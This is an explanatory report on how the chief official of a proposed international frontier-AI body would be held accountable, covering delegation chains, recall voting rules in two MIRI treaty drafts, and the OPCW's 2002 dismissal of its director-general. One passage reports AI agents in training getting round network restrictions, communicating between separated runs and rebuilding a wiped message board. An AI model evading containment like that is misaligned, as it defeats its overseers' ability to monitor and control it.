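# Accountability of the Officials Who Would Run an International Body for Frontier AI

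## How authority passes from national legislatures to an international official

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a handful of companies build them. Several proposals would let an international body decide who may train a larger system, who may inspect the computers and when a company has to stop. They include two treaty drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, and plans that governments, companies and scientists put forward in 2026. The proposed body is usually structured like older international organisations. Governments make its decisions in a council, and a permanent staff, the secretariat, does the work between meetings. One person heads the staff and speaks for the body, with the title of director-general, managing director or secretary-general. This report uses "chief official"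 for all of these.

Voters choose the chief official only indirectly. They elect a legislature, the legislature supports or at least oversees a government, the government sends a delegate to the council, and the council appoints the chief official. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation. Authority passes from each link to the next, and each link should be accountable to the one before it.

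### Answering and suffering consequences

In political speech, accountability can mean almost anything commendable in a public service. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, narrows it to a relationship between an actor, such as an official, and a forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. First, the actor has to inform the forum about his or her conduct and explain anything that went wrong. The forum can then question the actor and dispute the account. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement, keeps the same steps.

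Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Some say reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes a possible sanction in the definition, because without one the official is only supplying information. The forum, meaning the body the official answers to, need never use the sanction, and the sanction can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption, lost her public standing and her career through publicity alone. The forum can also leave the sanction to others. Audit offices, for example, expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency.

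A chief official who reports to the council every month and takes questions for two hours is answerable to it, but has little accountability if nobody can remove or overrule the official or refuse them a second term. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI companies. It argues that a written record of who decided what provides answerability, but that accountability begins only when the explanation can lead to a correction, an institutional change or a penalty.

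A veto is something else again. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, draw the line with the US Constitution. The president's veto is a check, since it stops an act before it happens, whereas impeachment is accountability, since it judges the act afterwards. A rule that the council must approve every order before it takes effect would be a check. A power to dismiss a chief official who issued a baseless order would be accountability. A treaty can contain either without the other, and the choice matters when days count, because a check delays every order and a later review delays none. (The prospect of the review still works in advance, on any official who would rather keep the job.)

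### One order, link by link

Suppose the body's inspectors, who belong to the secretariat, read a company's test logs and conclude that a half-trained model can break out of its test environment. The chief official orders a pause in the training run, the long computation that produces the model, and the company's government enforces the order. Three weeks later it emerges that the inspectors misread the logs. Holding the official accountable depends on who can discover such a mistake and who can act on it.

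The chief official has seen the logs, or a summary by people who have, and holds a manager's ordinary powers over the inspectors, so the official can oversee their work closely.

The council comes next. Its delegates know what the secretariat has circulated and what their own governments have discovered. Any delegate can question the chief official, but only the council as a whole can impose a penalty, by whatever vote the treaty requires. The heaviest penalty is recall, which means removal before the term ends.

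A government's foreign ministry can instruct its delegate and replace that delegate within a day, for any reason. It cannot instruct or replace the chief official, even one who is its own citizen. A delegate's job is to vote as instructed, whereas a chief official who takes instructions from one government violates the duties of the office. A single government can take only the blunter steps of withholding its contribution to the body or leaving it.

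The legislature can ask the minister how the delegate voted, and in a parliamentary system it can force the minister out of office. Some parliaments ask beforehand. Bovens cites the Danish parliament's committee on European affairs, and notes that ministers who have to explain their positions before a meeting in Brussels may have to change them if the explanation fails to convince. But legislators can only ask about what they know, and the logs are secret. At best, a small committee with security clearances reads them. The minister can also reply that the country's delegate opposed the order, or tried to have it lifted, but another member blocked the effort.

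Voters may learn that a pause took place, but years later they cast a single ballot on everything their government has done. They have no power over other countries' delegates, so if a foreign government shielded the chief official, they cannot vote out the people responsible.

In Bovens's account of the domestic chain of accountability, each link between the voters and the civil servants is both a forum, which judges, and an actor, which is judged. Parliament, for example, judges the minister and then answers to the electorate. Voters are only a forum, and civil servants are only actors. An international body lengthens the chain at the civil servants' end. Each actor up to and including the national delegate has one obvious forum, but at the council dozens of national chains converge on a single official.

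Blame is hard to place, even for someone with access to the files, when an inspector has misread the logs, a supervisor has signed off, the chief official has given the order and the council has failed to lift it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways of dealing with it. A forum can hold responsible the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member alike, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Most public organisations hold the person at the top responsible, and governments questioning an international body will probably do the same. Bovens thinks judging each individual's contribution is morally far more adequate for punishment, but it is the one approach that requires the forum to read the internal record.

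### Seven mechanisms

Supervision by the council is only one source of pressure. Grant and Keohane found seven accountability mechanisms already operating in world politics and gave an example of each.

| Mechanism | Who judges whom | Cost to the one judged | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation judge subordinates | Lost career opportunities | Authority of the UN Secretary-General |
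| Supervisory | States judge an international organisation and its head | Limits on action, loss of office | Executive boards of the World Bank and the IMF |
| Fiscal | Funders judge the agency they fund | Budget restrictions | Withholding of UN dues |
| Legal | Courts judge an official or agency | Anything from narrower authority to criminal penalties | International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers judge a firm or government | Dearer capital, or none | Capital markets refusing to finance developing countries during world financial crises |
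| Peer | Organisations judge their counterparts | Weaker ties and less support | An independent marine certifier's review of the dispute between Greenpeace and Shell over an oil installation |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public judge an individual or agency | Loss of prestige | Damage to US "soft power" from acting unilaterally |

The first four accountability mechanisms rest mainly on delegation, in which those who handed over the power judge its use. The other three rest on participation, in which the people affected judge it. The two can conflict. A World Bank that answers to the US Treasury Secretary may behave quite differently from one that answers to poor people. An AI body would face the same conflict between answering to the governments that signed its treaty and answering to everyone a missed warning could harm. Grant and Keohane doubt that there is a global public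 able to judge officials through anything like an election, so for now accountability has to rely mostly on delegation.

Only some of the seven accountability mechanisms, such as supervision and reputation, affect the chief official personally. A budget cut falls on the body, which then employs fewer inspectors. Courts are a weak check because treaties commonly grant international bodies and their officials immunity from suit in national courts. Markets have little direct influence over an organisation with no shareholders, though companies can press their own governments about what those governments do in the council.

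Grant and Keohane nevertheless conclude that international organisations are more accountable than firms, campaign groups or undemocratic states, because governments both supervise and fund them. They worry, however, that this accountability is to powerful states. They observe that senior World Bank officials who severely antagonised the US government, such as the Bank's former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign. Their favourable conclusion relies heavily on the Bank and the IMF, whose boards use weighted votes and can therefore act over the objections of a minority. It applies poorly to a council that needs everyone's agreement.

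People also disagree about what a chief official owes the council. Some see the official as an employee, who fails by departing in any way from the governments' wishes. Others see the official as a trustee, who has discretion and abuses it by exceeding the office's authority or working against its purpose. Grant and Keohane give judges as an example of trustees, because judges sometimes have a duty to defy those who appointed them. An official who decides on technical evidence whether a training run is dangerous looks much more like a judge than an employee. If the council could dismiss the official for an unwelcome but well-founded order, it would get obedience but have little reason to trust the inspections.

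### One official, many governments

Economists call whoever hands over authority a principal and whoever receives it an agent. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, adds that the principal must be able to take the authority back, or it has abdicated rather than delegated. He also distinguishes two situations that the literature tends to conflate. An agent may have several principals, each with its own authority over it. A US federal agency, for example, answers to Congress and to the president, and either can reward or punish it without the other's consent. Or the agent may have one collective principal, a group whose members must agree before it can hire, instruct or dismiss anybody.

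The chief official of an international body normally answers to a group of governments, which can change the official's terms only if enough of them agree. How many must agree depends on the treaty. Tierney's examples range from the World Bank's board, where as few as eight states could hold the required majority of shares, to NATO's council, where every member had to agree before a military commander in Kosovo could receive new terms.

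When the governments disagree, therefore, they issue no valid new order, so the old instructions stand and the official has more discretion. Under separate principals, the official might instead receive conflicting orders.

Tierney's evidence is the UN's search for weapons in Iraq. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It created a commission, UNSCOM, to check everything except the nuclear part, which it gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Council was united and gave the inspectors wide powers, including the power to choose undeclared sites to visit. UNSCOM later set up its own intelligence-analysis unit over the objections of the US representative, and in 1995 a unit to uncover concealment, over Russian opposition. In 1998 Russia and France complained that the inspectors were too aggressive. Each time, UNSCOM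 refused to soften its methods without an instruction from the Council as a whole, and the permanent members could seldom agree on one. In 2002 and 2003, while preparing for war, the United States tried repeatedly to influence what the Agency and UNSCOM's successor reported, and achieved very little.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US investigation, the Iraq Survey Group, spent more in one year than the UN inspectors had in twelve and found no evidence that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction when the war began. The inspectors had been doing their job well, yet the United States might well have replaced them if it could have done so on its own authority. Their accountability to the whole Security Council protected them from one angry member, but it would have protected incompetent inspectors just as well.

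Tierney takes the episode to show that formal rules bind even great powers, though he grants that one case cannot prove this in general. But he also reports that credible evidence emerged in 1998 and 1999 that the United States had sent intelligence officers with UNSCOM's inspectors, and that these officers had planted listening devices. Unlike ordinary UN employees, UNSCOM's staff did not have to sign the standard undertaking not to represent their home countries' interests. A strong member that cannot dismiss an official may find another way to influence the organization, and an AI inspectorate that borrowed experts from national agencies would face the same risk.

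### Consensus, unanimity and the default

A unanimous decision needs a vote in favour from every member, while a consensus decision passes if no member formally objects. A government that abstains or stays away therefore blocks a unanimous decision but not a consensus one. Consensus suits a government that dislikes a measure but doesn't want to be blamed for stopping it. Writers often don't distinguish clearly between the two. Tierney speaks of unanimity among the Security Council's five permanent members, but the rule he sets out requires nine of the fifteen members to vote in favour and none of the five to vote against, which is consensus among the five.

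Either rule leaves each government a veto over the council's decisions. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, estimated the authority of 72 international organisations as of 2010. They call the surrender of that veto pooling, and distinguish it from delegation to the organisation's own organs. A treaty can do a lot of one and none of the other. Heavy delegation with no pooling would be the awkward combination for frontier AI, because a chief official could stop a training run and any council member could block a correction.

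Who benefits when a council member blocks a proposal depends on the default, meaning what happens if the council reaches no decision. If a council of twelve works by consensus, and each member independently has a one-in-ten chance of objecting to any proposal (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance that nobody objects is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. In the other 72 per cent of cases, the outcome depends on which default the treaty sets.

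- A pause takes effect only once the council approves it. In 72 per cent of cases the training continues, and the company and its government have won.
- A pause takes effect at once and lasts until the council lifts it. In 72 per cent of cases an attempt to lift it fails, and the chief official has won.
- A pause takes effect at once and lapses after fourteen days unless the council confirms it. The chief official gets two weeks, and after that a single objection restarts the run.

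The members' views and the voting rule are the same throughout. The second version is close to reverse consensus, under which a proposal takes effect unless all members agree to reject it. Real governments do not object at random. A government whose company faces the pause will nearly always oppose approving it, and a rival may nearly always oppose lifting it, so the 28 per cent is probably far too high for the orders that matter most.

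If recall requires consensus, one friendly government can keep a discredited chief official in office, and where reappointment requires consensus, a single hostile government can block it for a good one. Either rule gives the official a strong reason to please one member, even though the official is formally accountable to the whole council.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, predates the plans of 2026. It lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question, but the open questions in its introduction do not include what should happen if the vote fails.

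### What is particular to frontier AI

Most of the above would apply to a fisheries commission, but such a commission can usually wait for its next meeting. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction) that OpenAI was training and testing got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that the company meant to keep apart. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but they made a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Delegates who wait for instructions from home cannot keep up with events of this kind, so a treaty has to let someone act first and account for their actions afterwards.

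Holding officials accountable afterward is not enough when nobody can reverse their decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control over such decisions exists only if someone can intervene beforehand. A wrongly ordered pause wastes money and time, but the council can hold the official accountable for it. If the chief official fails to order a pause that was needed, the harm may be irreversible by the time the council meets, which is an argument for letting more than one person give the order.

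Secrecy weakens the first of Bovens's stages, and therefore the other two. Test logs can reveal a company's methods and the holes in its security, so inspectors cannot publish them in full. For companies, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor should read the full record of each decision and the public should read a summary. They would allow the content of a record to be classified, but never its existence. An international body could adopt the same rule. Its delegates would still need a reader they all trust, which may be hard to find when governments suspect one another of spying.

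Member governments also have very unequal leverage. The leading companies and their computers are in a few countries, and an order to stop is effective only if the local government enforces it. Grant and Keohane found that very powerful states consistently face only peer and reputational pressure from outside. A chief official who depends on two or three such governments to enforce every order will listen to them more closely than to the other members, whatever the treaty provides.

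No existing international body can order a company to pause a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that different parties hold the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with no structure connecting them: evaluators can warn, and governments can regulate inside their own borders. The known proposals would therefore create new powers. The closest precedent is the Security Council's order to Iraq, which shows that a council of states can demand the end of a weapons programme and send in inspectors. But the Council was dealing with one defeated country, and it left enforcement to the member states. Governments have not tried giving a standing official the authority to halt private companies' work in several powerful countries at once.

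## Two drafts of a superintelligence treaty and the power to recall the director-general

Two treaty drafts linked to MIRI would put inspectors in every country that signs, including the United States and China. The inspectors would work under a director-general who could tighten the rules on AI training overnight. Under either draft, a council could recall the director-general, but the two councils are so different that a discredited one might be removed within days under one draft and stay in office until the end of the term under the other.

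The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft warns that its writers are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. In November, MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which keeps much of the September wording but puts two states in charge.

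Both drafts ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), less than developers were already using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need supervision, and smaller ones need no permission. Anyone with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must keep their chips in a declared facility. The treaty itself therefore forbids the next, larger frontier model, and the chief official's job is to adjust these limits, decide on exceptions and catch violators.

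The September draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency that resembles the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose member states voted out a director-general in 2002. The November draft has an Executive Council, with a Coalition Technical Body as its secretariat.

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected for two years | The United States and China, with room to add others |
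| Director-general's term | Four years, renewable once | Four years, renewable once |
| Recall | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus, if recall is a "proactive" decision |
| Emergency change to the limits, after thirty days | Lapses unless a majority of those voting approves | Lapses unless both members approve |
| Exemption from the training limits | Needs two-thirds of the council | The technical body grants it, and either member can veto |
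| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Goes ahead if the agency has not responded within thirty days | Needs written approval from a US and a Chinese inspector |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Consensus |

### What the director-general controls

The director-general exercises most of their power through the secretariat's staff. The secretariat can refuse a supervised run if it doesn't get enough access to the training data. It can order owners to switch off chips when it cannot verify what the chips are doing. It can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour.

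The director-general personally decides which activities, such as medical software or self-driving cars, are safe enough to exempt, and whether to release detailed test results to governments or the public, which is allowed if it could reduce the chance of human extinction. Under the September draft, the director-general can also create and disband the secretariat's divisions, including the one for legal compliance.

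The secretariat can also propose routine changes to technical definitions and inspection methods. Under the September draft, a change needs a majority of the council, while under the November draft, it stands unless the council vetoes it.

The pause has no time limit in either draft. It lasts until the secretariat considers it safe for training to continue, so a pause based on misread logs would not expire. Under the September draft, eight of the council's fifteen members could presumably lift it, because the council oversees the secretariat and decides most matters by majority, though no article explicitly provides for this. Under the November draft, either member can veto what the technical body does, so the government of the company concerned could lift a well-founded pause alone. A Chinese inspector who had approved an American run at the start could do little about it, since the article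 on training has no procedure for withdrawing approval once a run has begun.

### Day 31

The director-general has emergency power to immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that owners must declare, or the boundary of restricted research (work on algorithms and chips that the treaty forbids or supervises) if waiting would pose a security risk. Any change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

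Scher and colleagues set the cluster limit at sixteen chips partly because sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If somebody discovered an algorithm that got far more out of a small cluster, and the director-general halved the limit to eight the same day, the owner of twelve chips would have to declare them and move them into a monitored building.

Under the September draft the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes. A majority of the members present and voting keeps the new limit, which means eight votes if all fifteen take part. Under the November draft the United States and China must both approve. If China approves and the United States does not, the limit returns to sixteen on day 31 and the twelve chips leave monitoring again. The United States doesn't have to show that the change was a mistake, only to withhold its agreement until the thirty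 days run out. (Under reverse consensus the new limit would stay unless both states rejected it.)

If each member independently approves with a probability of 0.8, the new limit survives with a probability above 0.99 under the September draft and 0.64 under the November draft. If one member is determined to let it lapse, the probability is still about 0.99 under the September draft but falls to zero under the November draft.

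MIRI has described the November rule in two ways. Under its May 2026 *Summary*, emergency changes can last up to thirty days before they require the council's approval. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI writes that the changes remain in force for thirty days "unless the Council objects". Under the second version, the council could end a change early, and because either member can veto the technical body's decisions, a single state might end it on the first day. Negotiators would have to settle which version applies, because an emergency power that any objection can end is of little use against the state most likely to object.

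Blocking an approval loosens control in this example because the emergency change was a tightening. Blocking an exemption has the opposite effect. Suppose the technical body wants to let a hospital group train a medical model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the November draft, a single veto stops the exemption and the ban applies. Under the September draft, six of the fifteen members can stop it by withholding their votes. The voting rule therefore doesn't consistently favour either side, since a government that wants less AI development should block exemptions but approve emergency tightenings, and one that wants more should do the opposite.

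This weakens one of Scher and colleagues' arguments for consensus, that it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. Consensus does prevent one member from relaxing them through amendments, which need the agreement of every council member, or through exemptions, which any member can veto. But one member can still undo an emergency tightening by waiting.

Under the November draft, inspectors can partly make up for the lapse of an emergency cut in the 10²⁴ limit. Runs just below the old limit become legal again, but each still needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so the state that wanted the lower limit can refuse them one by one. It has no such remedy for clusters too small to be declared, or for research that someone publishes once it becomes legal again on day 31.

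The September draft has a different weakness. It has no rule against reissuing a change after it lapses, so a director-general could keep a limit in force for months unless the council rejected each reissue or recalled the director-general.

### Whether recall is a "proactive" decision

The November council needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions, but either member acting alone can use the veto over the technical body. Recalling the director-general doesn't fit neatly into either category.

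Recall is more naturally read as proactive, because it changes the status quo, undoes an appointment that both states made together, and leaves a vacancy that only both can fill. In MIRI's summary, the council also performs its governance functions by "unanimous consensus", such as appointing the director-general and overseeing the technical body.

One can also see recall as a kind of veto. The director-general took office with the consent of two governments, and a government that has lost confidence in the official uses recall to withdraw its consent. It can already block everything the official does, so letting it remove the official too might seem a small further step.

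Letting either state recall the director-general would be a large step in practice. The official would have two separate principals, in Tierney's sense, and would lose the protection that the UN's inspectors in Iraq had against Washington. If staff found something awkward in a Chinese or American data centre, the director-general would know, even before reading the findings, that the state concerned could recall him or her. The reading that denies each state this power on its own therefore protects good officials as well as bad ones.

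MIRI's phrase "unanimous consensus" creates a smaller ambiguity, because an abstention by China would block the official's removal under unanimity but not under consensus. The September draft avoids the whole problem by giving recall its own voting rule.

### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose a director-general has plainly failed, and each council member independently favours recall with a probability of 0.8. Suppose also that any member who doesn't favour recall objects to it. With two members deciding by consensus, recall passes with a probability of 0.8², or 0.64. With fifteen members deciding by consensus it passes with a probability of 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.035. If ten votes out of fifteen are enough, the probability is the sum of the chances of exactly ten, eleven and so on up to fifteen votes in favour:

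$$\sum_{k=10}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{15-k} \approx 0.94$$

A good rule also has to keep a competent official in office. The last column below covers the case where the director-general has done well but each member still wants a dismissal with probability 0.1, perhaps because of an unwelcome order.

| Rule | Failed official | Failed official, one member certain to object | Competent official |
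|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, either can recall | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Two members, consensus | 0.64 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fifteen members, ten votes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.0000002 |
| Fifteen members, consensus | 0.035 | 0 | Practically 0 |

Two members deciding by consensus do tolerably well, with a 0.64 probability of recall, but this falls to zero if one of them decides to protect the official, however strong the evidence is. Among fifteen members, one protector lowers the probability only from 0.94 to 0.87. It falls to 0.75 with two protectors, 0.56 with three, 0.32 with four and 0.11 with five, and six can block recall altogether.

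The ten-vote rule does well in every column, but its lead depends on members deciding independently. Governments read the same reports and follow their allies. If one report convinces everybody or nobody, recall passes with a probability of 0.8 under every rule in the table, whatever the size of the council. The real figures for fifteen members probably lie between these two cases, and they depend on how many votes a great power can bring with it.

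The five permanent members of the Security Council could not block a recall on their own, because it requires ten votes and there are ten elected members. But all ten would have to agree, and some of them will depend on a permanent member for trade or defence. The September draft is unclear about whether the required two-thirds is of the whole council or of those who vote. The council needs only ten members present to meet, so seven votes could be enough if only votes cast count. Six members could prevent a meeting by staying away.

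With only two states on the council, the director-general seems more likely to have a protector than the word "independently" suggests. Most of the companies whose runs the body would supervise are American or Chinese. An official who repeatedly rules in favour of one country's companies gives that country a reason to object to recall, and its objection alone is enough to block it. Appointment by consensus helps somewhat, since neither state will accept a candidate who obviously favours the other. The fixed term also helps, because either state can presumably refuse to renew it, but an official who goes wrong in the first year could stay for three more. Once the term has been renewed, the official cannot be renewed again and no longer has this reason to satisfy both states.

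### Stopping the acts but keeping the person

Under the November draft, either government can cancel almost any decision the director-general makes, but both must agree to remove the director-general. Both rules preserve the status quo when the governments disagree, by blocking the director-general's decisions and keeping the director-general in office.

For a state that fears an overzealous director-general, this may be satisfactory. It can veto each pause, each changed definition and each exemption as it comes, and the official can stay in an office with little left to do. (That gives the state a check on the official but no accountability.)

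A negligent official is a harder problem because neither state has a decision to veto when the technical body ignores a worrying test result. Ordering the body to act and replacing its head are presumably both proactive decisions, so the state that benefits from the neglect can block them. The official might be doing what that state wants without ever having received an instruction.

Scher and colleagues mostly let the two most powerful members rely on themselves, so that they would not depend on the director-general's honesty. Each has its own inspectors at every supervised run and runs its own verification effort with its intelligence agencies. In the last resort, any party can take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. These arrangements protect the two powers from a bad official but do not correct the official's conduct,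 and they give much less protection to a state with no satellites and no large intelligence service.

### What the other articles add

The recall provision in *Article III* of the September draft states only that the council can recall the director-general by a two-thirds majority. It lists no offences and requires no hearing or statement of reasons. The later articles on information, disputes, model tests and revision, which are similar in the two drafts, don't supply grounds for recall either.

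The disputes article comes closest. Any party can raise a concern about how the agreement is working, but must address it to another state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. A complaint about the director-general could not be addressed to a state in this way, and the director-general receives a copy of every concern. The penalties are also suited to states, since the council can demand extra monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Both drafts treat disclosing a whistleblower's identity as a violation subject to these same penalties, which are of no use if the person who leaked the name works for the secretariat.

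Neither draft provides for anyone independent to inspect the secretariat. The article on reviews covers only the secretariat's tests of AI models. Secretariat officials choose the methods and run the tests, and they may, but need not, give governments a summary. The September draft lists seven technical divisions that the secretariat would start with, from chip tracking to finance, and none is an audit office outside the director-general's control.

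The drafts differ most in what council members can find out. Under the September draft, the agency keeps information about reported training runs confidential unless it decides that a run violates the treaty. The council is part of the agency, so the secretariat could probably brief it, but the article on training doesn't require this. A director-general who wrongly cleared a dangerous run would also be deciding that there was nothing to disclose, so the fifteen-member council has a workable recall vote but may not learn when to use it. Under the November draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This two-member council will probably learn of a failure but may be unable to agree on a recall.

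Parties must pass whatever laws they need to penalise forbidden research, but no article requires reports to parliaments or obliges the director-general to appear before one. For secrets gathered while checking on researchers, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the intelligence agencies' "third party rule", which forbids passing on shared information without the permission of the agency that supplied it. They note that this rule can exclude even oversight bodies. A committee of legislators with full security clearances might then need a foreign intelligence service's permission to read the file on a director-general whom its own government helped to appoint.

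The whistleblower article covers employees, public officials and anyone else with material information, so an inspector on the secretariat's staff could plausibly qualify. It requires parties to prohibit retaliation and offer asylum, and it voids secrecy agreements that would prevent a protected disclosure. But it covers only reports of treaty violations and of activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. An inspector who reports that the director-general suppressed an alarming test result has a fair claim to protection, while one who reports favouritism in hiring probably doesn't. Another limit is that the duty not to retaliate falls on governments, whereas the inspector works for the secretariat, which also runs the reporting channel. The inspector can go to a government instead, but would then look like that government's agent.

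Only the September draft gives states outside the council a real say. All parties meet in a conference at least once a year, with one vote each. They set overall policy, adopt the budget and fill five of the ten elected council seats every year, so two rounds of elections could replace every elected member. The conference can't dismiss a director-general itself, but it can elect governments to the council that are willing to do so. Any party can propose an amendment, but it is considered only if a third of the parties support it, and a single rejection defeats it.

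Under the November draft, the other parties attend a review conference every three years and place a representative in the division that defines restricted research. They can raise disputes, request inspections and recommend amendments, but they must send their recommended amendments through the director-general, and the council need not adopt them. Amendments take effect once the council's members agree, without a vote by the other parties.

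### Two states or fifteen

The United States and China lead in frontier AI, and no agreement would work without both. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because they think voting power should reflect this. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly, which is easier when fewer governments have to approve a change. Other states with particular power over AI development could join later, though MIRI's summary describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries.

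The point about power is serious. Under the September draft, ten elected members, none with a large AI industry, could dismiss a director-general whom both Washington and Beijing trusted. The two governments might then leave or stop cooperating, and the agency has no means of its own to make them stay. If the strongest members will not respect a recall vote, the power to recall is weaker than the voting rules imply.

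Against the small council, the strongest evidence comes from MIRI's own account of who matters. Its post on outside countries names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players, because they control crucial links in the supply of AI chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print such processors. Under the November draft, production stops at any plant whose output the parties cannot track, until the technical body declares itself satisfied. The council can also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. The director-general's decisions could thus close factories in places that have no vote on who the director-general is. (Taiwan might not be able to sign as a state at all, given Beijing's claim to it.)

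Smaller countries have a similar complaint. The same post concedes that monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and that they have less intelligence capacity of their own. They would rely more on the secretariat's competence than the two great powers would, but have less say over who leads it.

A two-member council would mostly be judging the director-general's decisions about its own members' companies, so both members would have an interest in nearly every case. Under the September draft, they would have two of the fifteen votes.

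Speed and geopolitical weight are good reasons to let two states set the training limits, but weaker reasons to let them alone decide whether to recall the director-general. A recall seldom has to happen within a day, and it doesn't change either state's obligations. A treaty can give the two decisions to different voters.

Adding members to the November council without changing its voting rule would make recall harder. If each member independently supports recall with a probability of 0.8, the probability of consensus falls from 0.64 with two members to 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. The two founders would do better to change the rule before they admit anyone, because the change requires consensus and any member admitted earlier would also have to agree to give up its veto.

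## Removing a director-general by vote: the chemical weapons organisation in 2002

In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, three years before the end of his term. The OPCW's treaty had no recall clause like the one in MIRI's September draft. A tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but by then his successor had been in office for almost a year.

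### An appointment with no rule for ending it

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors check that governments destroy their chemical weapons and visit chemical plants to see that nobody is making more. All member states meet in a Conference, where each has one vote. The OPCW also has an Executive Council of 41 members and a Technical Secretariat led by the director-general.

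The Conference appoints the director-general for four years, on the Council's recommendation, and can renew the appointment once. The director-general and the inspectors may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and are responsible only to the Conference and the Council. Governments must not try to influence them. No article deals with dismissal. The OPCW's legal adviser told the Council that the Conference therefore could not remove a director-general during a term (*Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion*, 2002). On this view, the time for dissatisfied governments to act was 2000, when they could have declined to renew Bustani's appointment.

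Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the Conference gave him a second by acclamation. He said the early renewal was the United States' idea. The OPCW later claimed that some governments already had doubts about his management and accepted him only because nobody else was standing. He replied that a year was plenty of time to find another candidate. After the early renewal, members could no longer replace him by declining to renew his first term, which had been their only undisputed way of doing so. His second term ran to May 2005 and was the last he could have.

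### The charges and his replies

In May 2001 the American representative publicly thanked Bustani for his "tireless work". By late January 2002 the United States wanted him to leave. A US official told the Arms Control Association that Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined the United States in quietly approaching Brazil, and that the final grievance was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee. Brazil answered that it had no say in Bustani's future. On 28 February the United States asked him directly to resign, and he refused.

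In March the State Department circulated a list of thirty complaints, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). Its spokesman cited financial mismanagement, demoralised staff and ill-considered initiatives. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, gave the fullest public account of the complaints in a speech to the Conference (included in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*). He accused Bustani of deficit spending in 2000, capricious personnel decisions and contempt for the Council. He also said that the Council had struggled to get accurate figures from Bustani during the financial crisis of 2001, when the OPCW was cutting back its inspections. If true, that was a serious failure of accountability in Bovens's sense, because the Council needed those figures to judge the spending.

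Bustani replied in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002) that the organisation's budget counted as income the money that states with chemical weapons would repay for inspections. In 2000, he wrote, one state fell behind with destroying its weapons, so the OPCW neither carried out the inspections nor received the repayments. He said that auditors had found no mismanagement and that the chief financial and administrative officers had all been Americans nominated by Washington. He added that the United States was responsible for 22 per cent of the budget, was 1.6 million euros in arrears and had insisted on a total too small for the planned work. He admitted that staff morale was sometimes low, but blamed the uncertain funding.

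The director-general believed the real objection was to how he ran inspections. He told the Conference, in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), that he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country and had resisted one member's demand for a copy of every inspection report. He also thought he was being punished for trying to bring Iraq into the Convention. An unnamed State Department official said it was silly to think he stood in the way of an invasion of Iraq.

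Outside observers were divided over Bustani. Douglas Scott, head of the Markland Group, a Canadian organisation concerned with disarmament treaties, found no legal ground for dismissal among the thirty complaints. He traced about a quarter of them to a budget shortage, which he blamed largely on the United States. Trevor Findlay, director of the London verification centre VERTIC, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but agreed that the OPCW's management and transparency were poor. He thought Bustani's struggle to stay had damaged the organisation further.

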